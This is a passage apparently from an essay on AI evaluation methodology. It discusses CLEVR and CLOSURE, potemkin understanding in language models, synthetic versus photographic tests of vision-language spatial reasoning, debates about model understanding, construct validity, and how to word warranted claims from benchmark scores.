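In 2016 the best model scored about 70% on CLEVR. Within three years, several scored between 97% and 99%. One of them, FiLM, uses the question to adjust how a convolutional network processes the image. For each feature the network computes, the question determines a multiplier γ and an offset β:

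new feature = γ × old feature + β

This fairly general method scored 97.7%. Another system, NS-VQA, scored 99.8% by translating the question into a program, turning the image into a list of objects, and running the program on the list. Its developers defined what every function in those programs does.

Johnson and colleagues had a hand-written program in mind when they warned that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". NS-VQA comes close to such a program, except that it learned to read the questions and images. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) note in *CLOSURE* that using NS-VQA outside CLEVR could take much more adaptation and new data than using FiLM.

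CLOSURE tests whether high scores on CLEVR carry over to new questions built from familiar parts. Some CLEVR questions identify an object by matching, as in "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube". Others ask whether two objects have the same colour, but these never identify an object by matching. CLOSURE combines the two, for example by asking whether the rubber object that is the same size as the grey cylinder is also the same colour as a small block. It has seven such combinations, each with 3,600 test questions about CLEVR's own images.

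All the existing models the researchers tested often struggled. The difficulty came from how the phrases were combined, since the images and the phrases themselves were of familiar kinds. Part of the difficulty was translating the questions into programs. But one type of model, made of separate modules that can be connected in any order, often failed even when given the correct program. The researchers suspected that its modules were passing too much information to each other. A new version, whose modules passed on much smaller outputs, did far better when the modules were arranged in new ways.

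A score of 97.7% on CLEVR is strong evidence that a model can answer CLEVR-style questions about CLEVR-style images. It doesn't show whether the model can recombine the phrases in those questions, because the training and test questions came from the same generator.

Researchers can always invent another rule that fits every item in a suite and fails somewhere else. If they had to exclude all such rules, no score could count as evidence. In practice, they need to exclude only the rules that a model is likely to have learned, but it is hard to know which ones those are.

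### Exams for people and exams for models

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

They define this formally. Let X be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation f labels each of them valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of items S for which

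if a person's f agrees with f* on every item in S, then f = f* on all of X.

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with the correct rule f* on every question in the keystone but not on every question in X. This can happen because a keystone excludes every rival rule that people follow, but a model may follow one that no person would.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

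| Task | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | about 28 |
| Produce an example | 40 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40 |

GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then paired "out" with "soft", and when asked whether they rhyme, answered that they don't.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. It also objects that the paper doubles its error rates, so it halves all three. But according to the paper's notes, only the first of these three figures was doubled. It appears there as 55%, and the other two should stay at 40%.

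The lack of a human baseline is the more serious problem. The researchers claim that no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers, but their evidence is a set of examples they judged people would get right. Asking the same people both to define the concepts and to do the tasks would test the claim. The study does answer another worry, that one correct definition is too little to show that a model has a concept. When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, its performance on further questions improved only modestly.

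Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in about 2%. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to questions it had written, about a third of its verdicts were wrong by its own account. A model can therefore be consistent in one use of its knowledge and inconsistent in another, as PotARCin also found with grid puzzles.

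### From drawings to photographs

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models on drawings and photographs. Each drawing showed three items of equal size in a row or column, and the model had to identify one from its position, for example by naming the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The photographs came from What'sUp, a set of pictures of one object beside another. They merged pairs of these pictures so that each image showed a shared object with another object on each side.

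| Model | Drawn squares (%) | Pictures of real objects in the same layout (%) | What'sUp photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 | 96 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 99 | 62 |
| Pixtral 12B | 55 | 63 | 44 |

Four of the five models scored at least 98% on the squares and between 62% and 88% on the photographs. The squares task was too easy for all four, so it couldn't show the large differences among them.

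The middle column shows that realistic objects were not enough to cause the drop. The photographs also had real backgrounds, varied sizes and positions, and perhaps visible joins from the merging. Adding these one at a time to the drawings would show which matter.

The drawings revealed more about how the models did the task. They led the researchers to a signal for the order of objects, which the vision encoder spreads across the whole image, including the background. Strengthening this signal improved answers about ordinary photographs, raising Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% for equally simple changes in random directions. For the main results, the researchers chose the strength separately for each image, which makes the method look better, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose it using other images. On the merged photographs, the change corrected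 43% to 55% of the failures, so many of those failures came from a weak signal rather than a complete lack of information about position.

Other researchers have tested more directly whether results from generated images hold for real ones. For *3DB*, a program that renders scenes to find an image classifier's weaknesses, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) arranged objects in a real room to match rendered scenes and found that the results largely carried over. In *ImageNet-X* (2022), Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues had people label ordinary photographs for 16 factors, such as pose, background and lighting. Such labels can show whether a weakness found in drawings also appears in photographs, but they isolate its cause less well than a crossed design does, because the factors in photographs still occur together.

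Training gives another kind of evidence. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained five models to say which of nine regions of an image contains an object, a task on which guessing would score 11%. The training set had about 1,300 drawings, each of one shape on a black background, balanced across positions. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same number of questions about photographs, balanced by position and type of object. They tested the models on new drawings and on photographs from COCO, a large public collection.

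| Model | Drawings, before training (%) | Drawings, trained on drawings (%) | Photographs, before training (%) | Photographs, trained on drawings (%) | Photographs, trained on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67 | 100 | 45 | 65 | 64 |
| Molmo | 62 | 96 | 37 | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 | 99 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42 | 100 | 30 | 43 | 67 |
| CLIP | 12 | 100 | 22 | 22 | 36 |

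Before training, the models ranked in almost the same order on the drawings as on the photographs, with only Molmo and Qwen2-VL changing places. Scores on the drawings therefore predicted which models were better, although every model except CLIP scored much lower on the photographs.

After training, scores on drawings were no longer a good guide to scores on photographs. All five models were nearly perfect on drawings, but their scores on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%. CLIP learned the drawings completely but did no better on photographs than before. A suite is therefore a worse guide to performance on photographs once a model has trained on images like those in the suite.

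The other four models gained 13 to 21 points on photographs, so what they learned was not limited to the drawings. COCO scenes contain seven objects on average, and adding three distracting objects to each training drawing raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs by a further 12 points. Some of the remaining errors may be due to ambiguous positions, since a person who fills half a photograph can cover several of the nine regions.

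The paper also reports that training on drawings beat training on the full COCO set, which has about 161,000 questions about photographs. This is weak evidence for drawings, because training on the full set partly broke the models. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, produced only empty answers afterwards. The balanced set of photographs is the better comparison. The four models other than CLIP averaged 59% on photographs after training on that set, and 57% after training on drawings.

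### Three positions on "understanding"

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that passes such tests understands anything. In a sceptical argument from 1990, Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. At some point, the symbols have to connect to something outside language. This argument applies less directly to a vision-language model, which receives images, though it is debatable whether images alone provide the connection Harnad had in mind.

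On one view, understanding is a pattern of behaviour. A model understands "left of" if, across enough variations, its answers change when the relation changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. People judge each other's understanding this way, and outsiders can apply the standard to a model without seeing its internals. The main difficulty is deciding how wide a range of behaviour to require. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme but could not write a good rhyme, so whether it passed would depend on which of these tasks the test included.

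**Understanding as having the right mechanism.** Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when its answer comes from "sound circuitry". Sound circuitry consists of internal parts that reflect the structure of the subject, that the model correctly applies to the case, and that control the answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say what to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It suggested asking about visual disturbances, another symptom of preeclampsia. The symptoms in the prompt had activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about a symptom of its second most likely diagnosis. This is much better evidence that the model used the diagnosis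 than a probe finding the disease in its activations would be.

Queloz and Beckmann warn against expecting a single mechanism for each ability. To add 36 and 59, the same model uses one pathway that estimates a sum of about 92 and another that works out that the last digit is 5. Each is a crude shortcut, but together they give 95. So finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that the model's overall method is bad. Queloz and Beckmann would also describe the rhyming failure differently from Mancoridis and colleagues, because the model's knowledge of rhyme was real but didn't control what it wrote.

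Judging understanding by a model's internal mechanisms explains failures better than judging it by behaviour, but it is harder to apply, and the detailed evidence comes mostly from relatively small models. Behavioural tests are still needed, because a researcher has to know the correct answers in many different cases before judging whether a mechanism is sound.

Some researchers prefer to avoid the word "understanding" and describe models in statistical terms, and others care only whether the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. A 95% benchmark score doesn't settle this, because the patient may be unlike the benchmark's cases. The doctor needs to know whether the model responds to the causes of the disease or to superficial patterns. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction is still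 using the concept of understanding under another name.

The third position is still the most practical for reporting test results. A researcher can restate the doctor's question as a prediction about new cases and test it without settling what understanding is. The word "understanding" can also lead readers to assume abilities that nobody tested. People who hear that a model understands rhyme, for example, will expect it to write rhymes.

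### Construct validity

Avoiding the word "understanding" doesn't remove the problem of measurement, because "spatial reasoning" and "counting" are also broader than any test. Social scientists call such things constructs. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure a construct directly, as one can measure a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the construct. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things like personality, and Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for it. For a suite about "left of", they could work as follows:

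| Kind of validity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the important variations, including both shapes in the same half of the image |
| Convergent | Models that do well on this suite also do well on other tests of "left of" |
| Discriminant | The scores are not just a copy of the scores for something else, such as naming colours |
| Predictive | The scores predict how well models handle "left of" in later use |

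The nine-region test did well on one such check, since the untrained models ranked in almost the same order on drawings as on photographs. The squares from Cui, Prakash and colleagues can't provide much evidence of this kind, because four of the five models had nearly the same score.

Benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. They recommend stating which aspects of the phenomenon a benchmark leaves out and measuring the phenomenon's parts separately. A crossed suite makes it easy to measure the parts separately.

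### Wording a claim

Results support a claim if they would have been different had the claim been false. The first row of this table uses the invented model that fails on small diagonal shapes in the 864-cell suite, and the other rows use published results.

| Unwarranted claim | Warranted claim |
|---|---|
| The model understands shapes. | On plain drawings of four shapes, the model named 91% correctly (95% interval: 90% to 92%). All its errors were on shapes that were both 48 pixels across and turned to a diagonal, where it scored 46%. |
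| Vision-language models are blind. | Four models from 2024 averaged 58% on seven tests of simple geometry, where guessing gives 24%. |
| FiLM can reason about images. | FiLM answered 97.7% of new CLEVR questions correctly. This does not show that it can handle new combinations of the same phrases. |
| Qwen2-VL-7B understands left and right. | Qwen2-VL-7B made almost no errors when identifying one of three drawn squares by its position, but scored 73% on merged photographs. |
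| Language models only appear to understand concepts. | Seven models defined 94% of 32 concepts correctly, then got 28% to 40% of the answers wrong when using them. The study did not measure how often people do this. |

The warranted claims specify the models, the kind of item and, where it matters, the score expected from guessing. They are also easier to prove wrong. Someone who doubts the first claim can generate new small diagonal shapes and check whether the model still fails on about half of them.

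A score alone can't show how a model gets its answers, for example that it compares the positions of the two shapes. If the model is also right on items where the left-half rule fails, the researcher can say that its answers fit a comparison and do not fit that rule. To show that the model actually makes the comparison, the researcher would also need an experiment on its activations.
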